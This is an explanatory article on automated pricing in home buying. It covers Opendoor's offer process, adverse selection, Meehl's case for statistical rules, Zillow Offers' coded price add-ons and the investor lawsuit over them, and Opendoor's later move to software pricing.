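# Removing human experts from automated pricing in high-stakes purchases

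## How a model prices a purchase and what an expert can add

Automated pricing uses software to decide what to pay or charge for an item. Airlines have set fares this way for decades. More recently, companies have applied the method to houses, retail stock, car loans and nursing care, where a single wrong decision can cost thousands of dollars, or the same mistake can affect thousands of decisions. The software is called a pricing model or, in housing, usually an automated valuation model.

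Most companies that adopted pricing models already employed people, such as appraisers and retail buyers, who did the pricing by hand. Some companies still let these specialists override the model, which means changing or rejecting a price or decision it produced. Others restricted overrides or told staff to stop making them. Whether that was wise depends largely on private information, meaning facts that the specialist or the seller knows but that aren't in the model's data.

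House buying is the clearest case because each purchase is large and the buyer can soon compare its estimate with the resale price. An iBuyer is a company that uses software to make quick cash offers for homes and then resells them. Opendoor, which began in 2014, is the largest in the United States. It bought 8,241 homes in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year.

### The steps of an automated purchase

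Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 today. The steps below follow Opendoor's (2026) guide for sellers, but the house and the dollar amounts are invented. The owner first enters the address, size, number of rooms, condition and any recent improvements on the company's website. The model combines these details with county tax records, recent sales of similar homes nearby and local market trends. It returns a range of values, with a midpoint of $400,000 in this example, and a measure of confidence in the estimate.

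That figure is the house's value now, but Opendoor will sell it later, after repairs and a period on the market. The next step is to forecast the resale price and the time to sell, using mortgage rates, the season and the number of competing houses. This step also accounts for the cost of owning the empty house until it sells: property tax, insurance, utilities and interest.

Opendoor then deducts a service fee, which is 5% according to its filing, and a further discount from its valuation that it calls the spread. With a spread of 3% and $8,000 of repairs, the owner of the $400,000 house would receive $400,000 − $20,000 − $12,000 − $8,000 = $360,000, before closing costs. The company adjusts each offer for how certain it is of the valuation, so doubt about a house usually lowers the offer but does not by itself stop the purchase.

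The owner typically sees a first offer within minutes. If the owner is interested, Opendoor assesses the home in person or through photographs and video, collecting more than 150 facts about it on average. It makes a final offer within a few business days, which the owner can decline at no cost. If the owner accepts, Opendoor inspects the house, buys it, repairs it and lists it for sale, and the resale price becomes new data for the model. The contribution margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of buying, holding and selling the home. Opendoor's was 3.4% in 2025, or $13,600 on a $400,000 sale.

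A specialist can enter this sequence early, by supplying inputs. An assessor who records a sagging floor changes the price indirectly, by changing the data. Online estimates do not account for the inside of a home, as Opendoor tells sellers who find its offers low. A specialist overrides the model only by replacing its price or refusing to buy. An analyst might replace the price because the town has just rezoned the neighbourhood; Opendoor gives rezoning as an example of what its pricing team watches for.

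Opendoor has described the pricing staff who approve its model's prices before they reach the seller, many of them former appraisers, agents and brokers, as "a final set of eyes". *How Opendoor calculates your home’s value* (Gomez, 2018) already paired the valuation model with local pricing experts. Opendoor's 2025 filing is less clear about how much the staff still do. It says that the models generate offers "with limited human intervention", and a paragraph later that members of the pricing team review and finalise each offer once the assessment data are in. Both statements can be true if the first describes the quick offer and the second the binding one, but a reviewer who finalises every offer may still change very few.

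The last opportunity is an audit after resale, when staff compare what the company paid for each house with what it received. This is too late to change what the company paid, but it can reveal a pattern across hundreds of houses that no one reviewing single offers would notice.

Sellers also correct the model, but few will do so when its offer is too high. Opendoor does not take counteroffers, but it will re-evaluate an offer if the owner documents a wrong detail or a missed improvement.

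### Why buying punishes error more than estimating does

Zillow, the property website, publishes a free estimate of the value of most American homes, the Zestimate, but withholds it when the margin of uncertainty is too wide. *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) reproduces company figures that put the median error in March 2022 at 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for homes that were not. Once an owner lists a house, the asking price is public and the estimate moves towards it almost at once. An iBuyer often bids before a house is listed, when its value is hardest to estimate, although it can also use an assessment of the interior, which a public website lacks.

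If a website's estimate is too high on one house and too low by the same amount on the next, its average error is zero, and nobody has paid for either mistake. A company that bids has a different problem, because it buys only the houses whose owners accept. Suppose, ignoring fees and repairs, that it makes offers on 100 homes worth $400,000 each. Half the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones.

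| | Offers | Purchases | Error per home | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of $420,000 | 50 | 30 | +$20,000 | +$600,000 |
| Offers of $380,000 | 50 | 10 | −$20,000 | −$200,000 |
| All | 100 | 40 | +$10,000 (average of purchases) | +$400,000 |

The model is unbiased, since its errors across all 100 offers cancel out. But the buyer overpays by an average of $10,000, or 2.5%, on the houses it purchases, which is most of the $13,600 contribution margin on such a house. This effect is called adverse selection. Sellers tend to accept the offers that are too high, so the buyer's overestimates are concentrated among its purchases.

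The average overpayment is *e* × (*h* − *l*) / (*h* + *l*), where *e* is the size of the error and *h* and *l* are the shares of high and low offers that owners accept. It is zero when owners accept both kinds equally often. It grows as errors get larger and as owners get better at telling high offers from low ones. An agent's opinion or a neighbour's recent sale may be enough for an owner to tell the difference.

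Lowering every offer by $10,000 only partly fixes the overpayment. Half the offers are then $10,000 too high and half are $30,000 too low. Suppose acceptance falls to 50% for the high offers and 10% for the low ones. The company then buys 30 homes instead of 40, 25 at high offers and 5 at low ones, and still overpays by about $3,300 per home on average. The cut disproportionately drives away owners whose offers were already too low.

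In the example, all the houses are worth the same and only the offers differ. Real sellers also know things about their houses that the company may not. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, attribute this problem to speed, because a fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection and so the company relies on what the owner reports. The owner of a house with a damp cellar may get the same offer as the owner of an otherwise identical dry house, and has more reason to take it.

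A model's prices may also be biased upward before any seller responds. *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026) argues that past sale prices are winning bids, usually made by the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, so a model trained on them learns to predict more than a typical informed buyer would pay. This result is theoretical, and the bias matters less for a company that resells on the open market, because it too receives a winning bid. The bias would do the most harm when bidders become scarce between purchase and resale. Zillow's withdrawal from home buying in 2021, after heavy losses, fits this account, but it fits several others equally well, and the paper doesn't try to choose between them.

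### Where iBuyers trade

If adverse selection is as costly as the arithmetic suggests, an iBuyer should keep to houses that its model values accurately. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) tests this with deed and listing records from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County in suburban Atlanta. The deed records contain more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales.

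To measure how hard houses are to price without relying on prices that iBuyers had influenced, the study fitted a simple statistical model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed. The model used each house's recorded features, its location and the sale date. The study then compared actual prices with the model's estimates to find which features went with large errors. Houses on big plots, for example, were hard to price, probably because plots differ in their potential for building.

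iBuyers bought none of the houses in the most difficult quarter, even in cities where they were active. A predicted pricing error ten percentage points larger lowered the probability that the buyer was an iBuyer by 0.79 percentage points, in a period when iBuyers made only about 0.6% of all purchases. On the harder houses that they did buy, they earned their lowest returns. They also avoided houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. Gregor Matvos, one of the four economists, described the result to the radio reporters Vanek Smith and Ma as a concentration on standardised housing in a fairly narrow price range.

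Automated buying worked fairly well within that territory. iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for comparable homes, about $9,000 on an average house, and resold for 1.6% more than other sellers, for a gross spread of roughly 5%. Buchak and colleagues argue that the discount did not simply reflect worse houses, because those would also have resold for less and iBuyers seldom renovated. iBuyers' annualised return was 6.6 points higher than that of ordinary owners, and a rising market accounted for only about 1.5 of those points. However, the spread excludes the costs of labour, financing and repairs, and Tomasz Piskorski, a co-author, notes in an article for Columbia Business School that Opendoor and Zillow have both run persistent net losses.

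The iBuyers' prices may have left out facts that other buyers used. Recorded features, location and date explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer took part, and 68% when none did. Buchak and colleagues infer that ordinary buyers respond to things that are hard to code, such as the view or a neglected house next door. Some of the gap could also arise because iBuyers tend to buy standardised houses, whose prices are easier to predict from recorded data whoever buys them.

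To separate these forces, they built a simulated housing market and tuned it to the data. Owners in the simulation know whether their house needs hidden repairs, but the iBuyer receives only an imperfect signal. When the signal gets worse, the iBuyer has to cut its offers, owners of sound houses stop selling to it, and a larger share of the houses it buys are defective. Removing the signal reduces the iBuyer's market share from about 5% to just above 1%. In a summary published by Columbia Business School, Piskorski describes the same relationship, saying that a valuation error of just above 5% of a home's value can be enough to make the business collapse.

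In the simulation, however, a buyer as accurate as an iBuyer but ten days slower to close gets less than 1% of the market, because the customers are in a hurry. A fast buyer with a crude valuation method gets less than 2%. An analyst therefore fits the business if they can find the defect in an afternoon, but not if they need another fortnight. The model also estimates the typical hidden repair at only $1,490, which suggests that iBuyers already detect the worst problems or write them into the contract, and that a reviewer's work on an ordinary house has to cost little. Buchak and colleagues use a single setting for valuation accuracy, so their results do not separate the work of the software from that of the staff who check it.

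### Statistical rules and the broken leg

The argument over overrides is older than these companies. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book on two ways of forecasting how patients, students and parolees would turn out. A trained professional could study the case and form a judgement, or a clerk could enter a few recorded facts into a formula. Meehl collected about twenty studies that allowed a comparison, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, later found that the formula's weights did not need to be carefully chosen, since adding up the relevant factors with equal weight often matched or beat the expert.

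A formula has an advantage over a person partly because it gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person weighs them differently from one day to the next. People also grow more confident when the facts form a coherent story, whether or not the story helps them predict anything. An analyst who has toured a charming house may therefore be more confident in a price estimate that is no more accurate.

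Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the formula because the fact is certain, its effect on the outcome is obvious, and it is too rare for the formula to have a term for it. Meehl and his successors accepted such exceptions but warned that experts who are allowed to make them tend to make too many.

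An expert can correct a model's price for a house by pointing out an important fact missing from its data, such as a cracked foundation that the assessment missed or a rezoning decision from last week. A feeling that the street is "coming up" doesn't justify a correction, because recent sales already reflect most of what there is to know about the street, and nobody can check the feeling.

If Meehl's general finding applies here, prices that specialists have changed will on average be worse than the model's originals would have been, and a company will lose nothing by restricting overrides. If the broken-leg argument holds, some overrides will improve on the model's price, but they should be few and large, and each should rest on a fact that the model did not have and a colleague could verify. On either view, a stream of small adjustments to most offers is a bad sign. The broken-leg argument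 also implies that experts become less useful as companies record more. Once a sagging floor is one of the 150 items in the assessment, the model receives that fact as routine data, without an expert's override.

Evidence from outside housing somewhat favors Meehl's view but is not conclusive. Fu and colleagues cite a hiring study in which managers who rejected a job test's recommendation hired worse employees on average. They also cite criminal justice research in which algorithms predicted no better than people.

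Unlike the patients and students in Meehl's cases, sellers choose whether to be in the sample based on facts hidden from the formula, which makes an expert more useful. A defect that affects one house in fifty may affect one in ten of the houses an iBuyer buys, because owners of houses with the defect are the most eager to accept its offers. Broken legs are then more common than the model's training data would suggest, so looking for them is more worthwhile.

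Testing whether experts improve on the model's prices is hard. The company must record the model's original price, the final price and the reason for the change. Even then, there may be no evidence that the best overrides were right. If an analyst cuts an offer by $20,000 and the owner rejects it, the company has no resale price against which to check the analyst's judgment.

### Materiality

How much this matters depends on materiality, meaning here how much harm a wrong decision can do. A single decision can do a lot of harm when the purchase is large. A 10% error on a $2 million house costs $200,000, which easily justifies spending a few hours of a specialist's time looking for it. Individual review suits this kind of error because the relevant facts concern one house.

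A small pricing error can also do harm when many purchases share it. An overpayment of 1% on a $400,000 home is $4,000. Two competent appraisers could easily differ by more than that, so a reviewer would have no reason to object. The same overpayment on each of the 8,241 homes that Opendoor bought in 2025 would total about $33 million, compared with the company's contribution profit of $150 million that year. Opendoor argues that its risk per home should fall as it spreads its purchases over more markets and types of home. Spreading purchases does reduce the risk from independent errors, such as an undetected leak in one home and an undervalued garden in another, but not the risk from an error in the model that affects every purchase.

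An expert who approves offers one at a time can't easily spot an error shared across them, but an auditor with a few hundred resale results can. How much to spend on either kind of review depends on its cost and how often the reviewer is right. People can cause shared errors too. A manager who adds the same percentage to every offer in a city applies one judgement to every house the company buys there.

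## Zillow Offers: analysts' prices raised by coded add-ons

Zillow bought and resold houses through Zillow Offers from April 2018 until November 2021, when it announced that it would close the business and take a $304 million write-down on its stock of homes. According to former employees, the offers that caused the losses were higher than either the algorithm or the company's experts had proposed, because Zillow's system added a further amount. Many people remember the closure instead as the failure of a company that trusted an algorithm over its own experts.

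Evidence about what happened inside Zillow comes from its statements to investors, press interviews with current and former staff, and a securities lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow*. The fullest account is Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which draws on five unnamed former employees. Its claims are allegations by investors seeking damages, and no court has decided whether they are true. The complaint also quotes the press reports at length, so where they agree, both may rely on the same people.

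### The launch and the analysts' original job

Zillow's older business sells advertising and customer leads to real estate agents, and by 2018 its growth had slowed. Zillow Offers began as a test in Phoenix and Las Vegas and reached 22 markets by the end of 2019. Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in February 2019, set a target of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month and earning $20 billion in revenue within five years. Zillow's total revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion.

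Barton expected the cost per home to fall as volume grew. Zillow planned to make its money from fees and related services such as mortgages, and little from the resale itself. Its executives therefore spoke of a guardrail that would keep the return per home, before interest, within 200 basis points of zero. Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that the company wanted to make no more than 2% so that owners would not feel lowballed. On a $400,000 home, 200 basis points is $8,000, so a modest pricing error could push the return outside the range in either direction.

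According to the complaint, Zillow traditionally started from the Zestimate, its free online estimate of a home's value. Pricing experts then adjusted that figure, and other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow based its first offer on the results. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the house and deducted repair costs to reach a final offer.

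Parker and Putzier reported that Zillow had more than 100 pricing analysts, who checked the algorithm's figures against comparable sales. The Real Deal (2021), a property trade publication, reported that Zillow used pricing specialists, and occasionally agents, to resolve discrepancies in value. At this stage, analysts changed the algorithm's figures as an ordinary part of their work.

On 25 February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer on eligible homes in some markets. By June this covered about 900,000 homes in 23 markets. The *Order* (2022) of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in the investors' lawsuit describes the change as having "eliminated the involvement of a pricing expert". The quotation comes from the judge's summary of the case, written when the court had to accept the investors' allegations, so it is not a finding of fact.

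The description also applies only to the first offer. Zillow still inspected homes before making a final offer, and a former analyst quoted in the complaint described pricing homes for months after February. The change removed experts from one step for some homes, and it did not require Zillow to pay more than the Zestimate.

Zillow justified the change by citing the accuracy of its offers. Stan Humphries, its chief analytics officer, told Bloomberg television that when owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, the sale prices differed from its offers by less than 1%. This was weak evidence that Zillow had paid the right price for the homes it bought. Owners are more likely to refuse low offers, a form of adverse selection, so the refused offers should have fallen somewhat short of the eventual sale prices. If they were about right on average, the accepted offers may well have been too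 high.

### Why the Zestimate looked better on listed homes

The accuracy figures Zillow published for the Zestimate had a similar weakness. In March 2022, the median error for listed homes was 1.9%, or $7,600 on a $400,000 home, which is just inside Zillow's guardrail. For unlisted homes it was 6.9%, or $27,600 at the same price. Half of the homes in each group had larger errors. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), a teaching case on the closure, gives slightly higher medians for 2022, 2.4% and 7.49%.

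The gap exists mainly because a listed home already has an asking price. An owner or agent chose that price after walking through the rooms and comparing the house with its neighbours, so it can reflect things that are hard to record as data. Sam Chandan, a real estate academic at New York University, gave Parker and Putzier the example of a system that counts three bedrooms but may not register whether their layout makes sense.

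Inman's *What's The Deal With Zillow Changing Its Zestimates?* (2018) describes how this worked for one house in Carmichael, California. The owner listed it for $380,000, and the Zestimate was $380,414. When the house went under contract for $335,000, the Zestimate immediately dropped to $346,364. Ryan Lundquist, an appraiser in nearby Sacramento, concluded that the algorithm gave great weight to the list price. Zillow had previously said that list prices were never used in the calculation, but it told Inman that Lundquist was at least partly right in this case.

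If the Carmichael house sold at the contract price, the Zestimate's error fell from 13.6% to 3.4% within days, although the algorithm had no new data about the building. An error rate for listed homes therefore partly measures how well agents and owners set asking prices.

Zillow Offers often bid on homes that had no asking price. For these homes, its analysts supplied some of the judgement that an agent supplies for a listed home. The February change removed the analysts from the first offer on such homes, where the Zestimate had no asking price to follow. However, Zillow restricted these offers to eligible homes, a small share of the more than 100 million it values, and it may have chosen those it could value best.

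Asking prices also respond to the Zestimate. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023), a revision of the working paper that reproduced the March 2022 error rates, studies this influence in both directions. The economists used Zillow's updates to its algorithm, which change a home's estimate even though nothing about the home has changed. If sellers and buyers behave differently after an update, they are probably reacting to the estimate. Comparing Zestimates with sale prices would not separate cause from effect, because a good house raises both.

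They found that listing and selling outcomes responded significantly to the Zestimate, and that once an owner listed or sold a home, Zillow quickly updated the Zestimate for that home and for comparable ones. An error in the Zestimate could therefore affect a home's asking price, then its sale, and then the Zestimates for comparable homes.

In the economists' simulations, however, such disturbances faded, mainly because each step passed on only part of the change it received. In a made-up example, if a $10,000 error in a Zestimate raised the sale price by $5,000, and that raised the next Zestimate by $2,500, the error would keep shrinking with every round. The economists also found that the disturbance to the housing market in March 2020, when the United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19, faded within a few months.

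Fu and colleagues provide little support for the idea that feedback kept pushing the Zestimate higher in 2021, but their result leaves room for a smaller effect. When a company overpays for thousands of homes, each purchase becomes a comparable sale and adds a new error. The estimates could then stay somewhat too high, without spiraling, for as long as the overpaying continued.

This two-way influence also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. If a seller takes the asking price from the Zestimate and the Zestimate then moves towards the asking price, the two will agree closely whether or not either is a good guide to the home's value.

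### Project Ketchup

In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow's offers were too low because house prices were rising quickly and its models did not keep up. It earned 549 basis points per home before interest, far above its guardrail, but bought only 1,856 homes because too many owners turned it down. A former senior data scientist said in the complaint that managers concluded they were "under-modeling" the rise in prices. Parker and Putzier reported that a senior vice president called the shortfall "code red" in a meeting that spring. Zillow was also falling behind its main competitor, Opendoor.

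Zillow responded with an initiative called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up. According to Parker and Putzier, the company planned to buy more homes by offering well above the market value its algorithm and analysts had chosen.

Two former employees described in the complaint how the increase worked. One was an acquisitions analyst in a western region whose main job was to price homes. The analyst entered the details of a house into a pre-programmed spreadsheet to arrive at a price. Starting in about March 2021, the spreadsheet then added an "OCS" (Offer Calibration System) value. The analyst could change other values but not this one. Weekly emails told the analyst not to be "alarmed" if prices changed because of it.

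The other, the data scientist, knew the increases as Gross Pricing Overlays and believed the OCS value was one component of them. This employee said the first overlay began in late May or early June and averaged about 400 basis points. By the end of July, the overlays together had raised offers by a national average of 700 to 800 basis points. Parker and Putzier's sources said the gross pricing overlay could add as much as 7%.

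Suppose an analyst prices a home at $400,000 and, without any add-on, Zillow would earn 549 basis points, as it did in the first quarter. That is a profit of about $22,000, while the guardrail allows a profit or loss of up to $8,000.

| Coded add-on | Offer | Expected return per home |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | +$22,000 |
| 400 basis points | $416,000 | +$6,000 |
| 700 basis points | $428,000 | −$6,000 |
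| 800 basis points | $432,000 | −$10,000 |

On these figures, the first add-on looks like a reasonable correction, since it would have brought an excessive profit back inside the guardrail and made Zillow's offers competitive. The later increases would have wiped out the profit and left the company with a loss near or beyond its limit, even if house prices kept rising as fast as before. Slower price growth would have made the loss larger.

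In the analyst's experience, the add-ons began at around $10,000 and grew through April and May. In one example, the analyst priced a home at $800,000 and the system added $75,000, or 9.4%. The largest addition the analyst could recall was $100,000. The share of offers with an add-on rose from about a tenth at first to almost half by the summer and 90% by September.

The two employees' figures are hard to reconcile. If only half of the offers had an add-on in the summer, and the average increase across all offers was 7% to 8%, the affected offers must have gone up by about 15%, well above the analyst's example. The data scientist may have been averaging only the offers that received an add-on, or other regions may have used add-ons more. The figure of 700 to 800 basis points is best read as one employee's recollection of the scale.

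Zillow also raised its final offers in a less visible way, by deducting less for repairs. A former renovations manager for two markets in the south-western United States said that the average repair budget per house fell from between $8,000 and $10,000 to about $4,500. Other employees said that Zillow cut contractors' rates. According to the complaint, contractors began to turn down its jobs, and unrepaired houses piled up. Business Insider, which the complaint quotes, reported that holding a house cost Zillow about $225 a day. At that rate, a month's delay would cost $6,750, most of the $8,000 that the guardrail allowed on a $400,000 home.

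### Purchases and write-downs

The number of homes that Zillow bought rose more than fivefold in two quarters.

| Quarter | Homes purchased |
|---|---|
| January–March 2021 | 1,856 |
| April–June 2021 | 3,805 |
| July–September 2021 | 9,680 |
| October–December 2021 | 8,594 |

In the fourth quarter, Zillow bought only homes it had agreed to buy before it stopped signing new contracts. Even in the third quarter, it averaged about 3,200 purchases a month, below Barton's target of 5,000.

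Zillow's headline results showed no sign of trouble for several months. The company reported a return of 576 basis points per home for the second quarter, but that figure covered homes resold during the quarter, many of which it had bought before the largest add-ons. The data scientist believed that Project Ketchup unofficially ended around August, when managers could see they would reach their annual purchasing target, but did not think Zillow removed the overlays then. The analyst said the additions continued until November.

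On 18 October Zillow said it would sign no more purchase contracts that year, citing a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later it said it would close Zillow Offers and lay off about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million on those it still had to buy. Its share price fell 32% over two days (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, Reuters). CNN calculated from the company's results that Zillow had bought 27,000 homes since 2018 and sold nearly 17,000 of them.

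The write-down comes to about $31,400 for each of the 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the third quarter. That is 7.9% of a $400,000 home, almost the same as the total add-on the data scientist remembered. The expected fourth-quarter loss works out to $28,000 to $31,000 per home. The match with the add-on suggests that the add-ons may have caused the losses, but a misjudged forecast could have produced a loss of the same size. The comparison also assumes that the average home cost about $400,000 and that the write-down applied evenly to one quarter's purchases.

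Analysts at Bank of America examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and put up for sale. They also concluded that Zillow had overpaid, by large amounts in some cities (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*).

RealTrends (2021) described one two-bedroom house in Fountain Hills, Arizona. The owner listed it for $342,000 in May 2021 and had not found a buyer after 25 days. Zillow then offered $406,000, 19% more, and the agent told the owner to accept at once. By October Zillow was asking $364,000 for it.

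The agent, Antonio Pellegrini, blamed an online algorithm and a company too understaffed to look at the house properly. But the house was already listed at $342,000, and if the Zestimate tracked the asking price as it did in Carmichael, it would have been close to that figure. Much of the extra $64,000 would then have come from a later step, such as a forecast of rising prices or a coded add-on. This is only an inference, because RealTrends did not have Zillow's calculation. Either way, a reviewer who knew that no one had bought the house at $342,000 would have had good reason to refuse a price of $406,000.

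### What Zillow told its analysts

According to the analyst's account in the complaint, the analyst told a manager that the OCS value was "screwing the value" of homes, and the manager never followed up. Other analysts complained in a Slack channel to the machine learning team, which was "completely adamant" that its system was working and the amounts were correct. The account also mentions the emails telling analysts not to be alarmed. This account is the evidence that comes closest to supporting the popular story that Zillow told its experts to stop questioning the algorithm.

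Press interviews support parts of this account. Parker and Putzier reported that staff raised concerns about pricing in meetings and on Slack, but that these went largely unaddressed or staff were told the model was working as intended. Bloomberg reported, in a passage quoted in the complaint, that managers reassured worried staff that it was all part of the plan. When the data scientist asked why the adjustments were so aggressive, a superior said Zillow had an increased appetite for risk.

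These people described managers who let them object and then ignored or dismissed the objections. None described an order to stop asking questions, though such an order would have led to the same house prices, because the analysts could not remove the addition either way. The popular version is also wrong about what the analysts disputed. They objected to an amount added after their own work, which by most accounts management had decided to add in order to buy more homes. One former manager recalled that deliberate overpayment was a constant topic at regional meetings.

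It is unclear how far software determined the add-ons. The analyst believed that the machine learning team used them to predict a home's value 60 to 90 days ahead, though the complaint notes that this employee could not give a specific basis for the belief. The data scientist said that the pricing team set the values and that Zillow did not alter its algorithms to raise offers. Both may be partly right. The amounts differed between homes and regions, which suggests that some calculation distributed them, but management could still have decided their overall size. In that case, the machine learning team's claim that the system was working correctly would have been true only in the narrow sense that it was adding the amounts it was supposed to add.

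The witnesses also had their own interests. Zillow assessed the analyst partly on the accuracy of valuations, and the add-ons made those scores worse. Parker and Putzier's article discloses that the owner of the Wall Street Journal's publisher also owns a competitor of Zillow. Real estate agents, who supplied many of the early comments on the closure, benefit when the public concludes that software cannot replace local expertise. One source told GeekWire, a technology news site, that companies should stop trying to replace humans with technology. That is a reasonable opinion about automation, but it does not fit Zillow's process, in which more than 100 people priced homes and the company then raised their prices.

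### Forecasting error or management decision

Zillow told investors that it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to run a safe business. Its models had already missed the rise in prices by a wide margin in the first half of 2021, which supports this explanation. Forecasting was difficult because an owner could choose a closing date up to 90 days away, and Zillow then had to repair the house and find a buyer, so it might need to predict the resale price half a year ahead. The explanation also accounts for Zillow's decision to close the business, since it could have removed the add-ons and continued buying if they had been the only problem.

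Forecasting error accounts less well for the analyst's look-back reviews. Zillow asked the analyst to review why certain houses had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and the analyst always concluded that the add-on had made the house too expensive and that it would have sold at the original price. These reviews are limited evidence because they covered only houses that had failed to sell, the analyst was judging their own valuations, and no one can observe what would have happened at a lower price. Still, if forecasting alone had gone wrong, some of the analyst's original prices should have been too high as well.

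The investors say management overruled both the algorithm and the analysts to reach a purchasing target. This fits the timing of the purchases, the staff complaints and the size of the loss per home. Some journalists reached a similar view. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The House That Zillow Built* (2021) blamed the failure less on the company's tools than on how it used them, and Business Insider's sources blamed overexuberant managers. The surge in purchases is weaker evidence than the investors suggest, because Zillow also released a new version of the Zestimate in June 2021 and said the update would make about 30% more homes eligible for an immediate offer.

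The press has offered other explanations. Fortune (2022) reported that the algorithm was performing poorly in an overheated market by spring 2021 and that, according to analysts, the company overpaid because it believed its own inflated numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the data scientist's account, in which the model's prices were too low for the first four months of the year, unless the error changed direction soon afterwards. The founder of Farecast, which forecast airfares, argued in GeekWire that homeowners had beaten Zillow's model. This is adverse selection, and the add-ons would have made it more expensive by giving owners whose houses the analysts had already overvalued even more reason to accept.

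The forecasting and management explanations are compatible, and together explain more than either alone. In the first quarter Zillow earned about 5.5% per home, so it could have overestimated resale prices by that much and still broken even before interest. Add-ons of 7% to 8% removed this protection just as Zillow was about to buy five times as many homes. After that, even an ordinary slowdown in price growth would cause a large loss. Zillow's two main rivals faced the same market and reported record revenues for the third quarter, according to Parker and Putzier, although both reported net losses. Forecasting was evidently difficult for everyone, but the two rivals stayed in the business that autumn.

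### Whether a veto would have prevented the loss

If the analysts had been able to delete the add-on from any offer, they would probably have done so often. They had noticed the problem by spring, their performance scores depended on accurate prices, and an extra $28,000 on a $400,000 home is too large to mistake for an ordinary difference of opinion between two appraisers. Zillow would then have bought fewer homes. If it had kept buying at the first quarter's rate of 1,856 and still lost $31,400 on each, the third-quarter write-down would have been about $58 million instead of $304 million. The loss per home would probably have been smaller too, since the add-on was nearly as large as that loss.

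A veto would not have improved the analysts' forecasts, because they compared each house with recent sales, which lag behind a market that is changing direction. The analysts' prices, together with the models' forecasts, had been too low while home prices were accelerating. In a slowdown, the same method would tend to produce prices that were too high. The error would affect every house, so reviewing offers one at a time would seldom reveal it.

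The veto would also have conflicted with management's purchasing target. The higher offers were meant to make more owners accept, and Zillow would have missed the target if analysts had removed them. Managers had already built a field that analysts could not edit, so they probably would not have tolerated this for long. They might have limited the veto or moved more homes to the automatic Zestimate offer. A veto would therefore have protected Zillow only if management had been willing to miss its target to keep prices accurate.

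The most useful power would have been authority over the add-on itself. Zillow could already test the add-on through its look-back reviews, which compared what it paid with what the houses would sell for. A rule could have reduced the add-on automatically whenever those reviews showed expected losses beyond 200 basis points. But the first results would have taken 60 to 90 days, so the rule would have worked only if Zillow had also limited its purchases in the meantime. The first add-on came in late May or early June, so results would have started to arrive in August or September, when thousands of purchases were already complete or under contract.

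### *Jaeger v. Zillow*

Investors sued on 16 November 2021, two weeks after the closure. They argued that Zillow had misled shareholders about why it was buying so many more homes, a claim that did not depend on whether overruling the analysts was wise. On 5 August 2021, for example, Zillow told shareholders that its record purchases reflected progress in strengthening its pricing models. The investors alleged that the real cause was the overlays.

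On 7 December 2022 the US District Court for the Western District of Washington mostly denied Zillow's request to dismiss the case. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible legal claim. He let the investors rely on the unnamed former employees because the complaint gave each one's job, responsibilities and period of employment. He dismissed the claims about an exchange at a September 2021 conference, in which Zillow's chief operating officer called some cost improvements "durable", because the law gives some protection to statements about the future.

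On 23 August 2024 the same court allowed the case to proceed as a class action for people who bought Zillow stock between 5 August and 2 November 2021. Zillow appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against it on 26 September 2025. The appeal concerned what defences a company can raise in such lawsuits, not how Zillow priced homes, according to Wolfe (2026) in *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). By then the district court had set a trial for 13 September 2027 (Real Estate News, 2026).

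That trial will probably not take place, so a jury is unlikely to hear the former employees' account of the add-ons or Zillow's answer to it. On 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. Stempel reported that insurance would cover about $48 million of it and that Zillow's lawyers denied the accusations of fraud. A judge must still approve the settlement. Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, said that class members could first object or exclude themselves.

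## Opendoor: pricing and inspection handed to software

Opendoor, Zillow's main competitor in home buying, has since come closer than Zillow did to replacing its experts with software. Kaz Nejatian, previously chief operating officer of the online retail platform Shopify, became Opendoor's chief executive in September 2025. "We believe machines are better at pricing assets than humans," he told investors on 6 November, according to AllMind's transcript, *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call*.

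Within a year, Opendoor was buying four times as many homes per quarter. Its margins improved until June 2026, then fell sharply as mortgage rates rose and homes took longer to sell.

### What Nejatian changed

Nejatian said that until mid-October 2025, up to 11 employees worked on a contract when an owner offered a house through Opendoor's website. In many cases only one now did, "to audit the machine". Software had also begun to decide which repairs and renovations a house needed. An agent or employee recorded the house with an app, AI turned the video and audio into a profile of its condition, and a standardised inspection checked the profile. Opendoor was completing almost 750 assessments a week with AI. Each took about ten minutes once the recordings were in, instead of close to a day.

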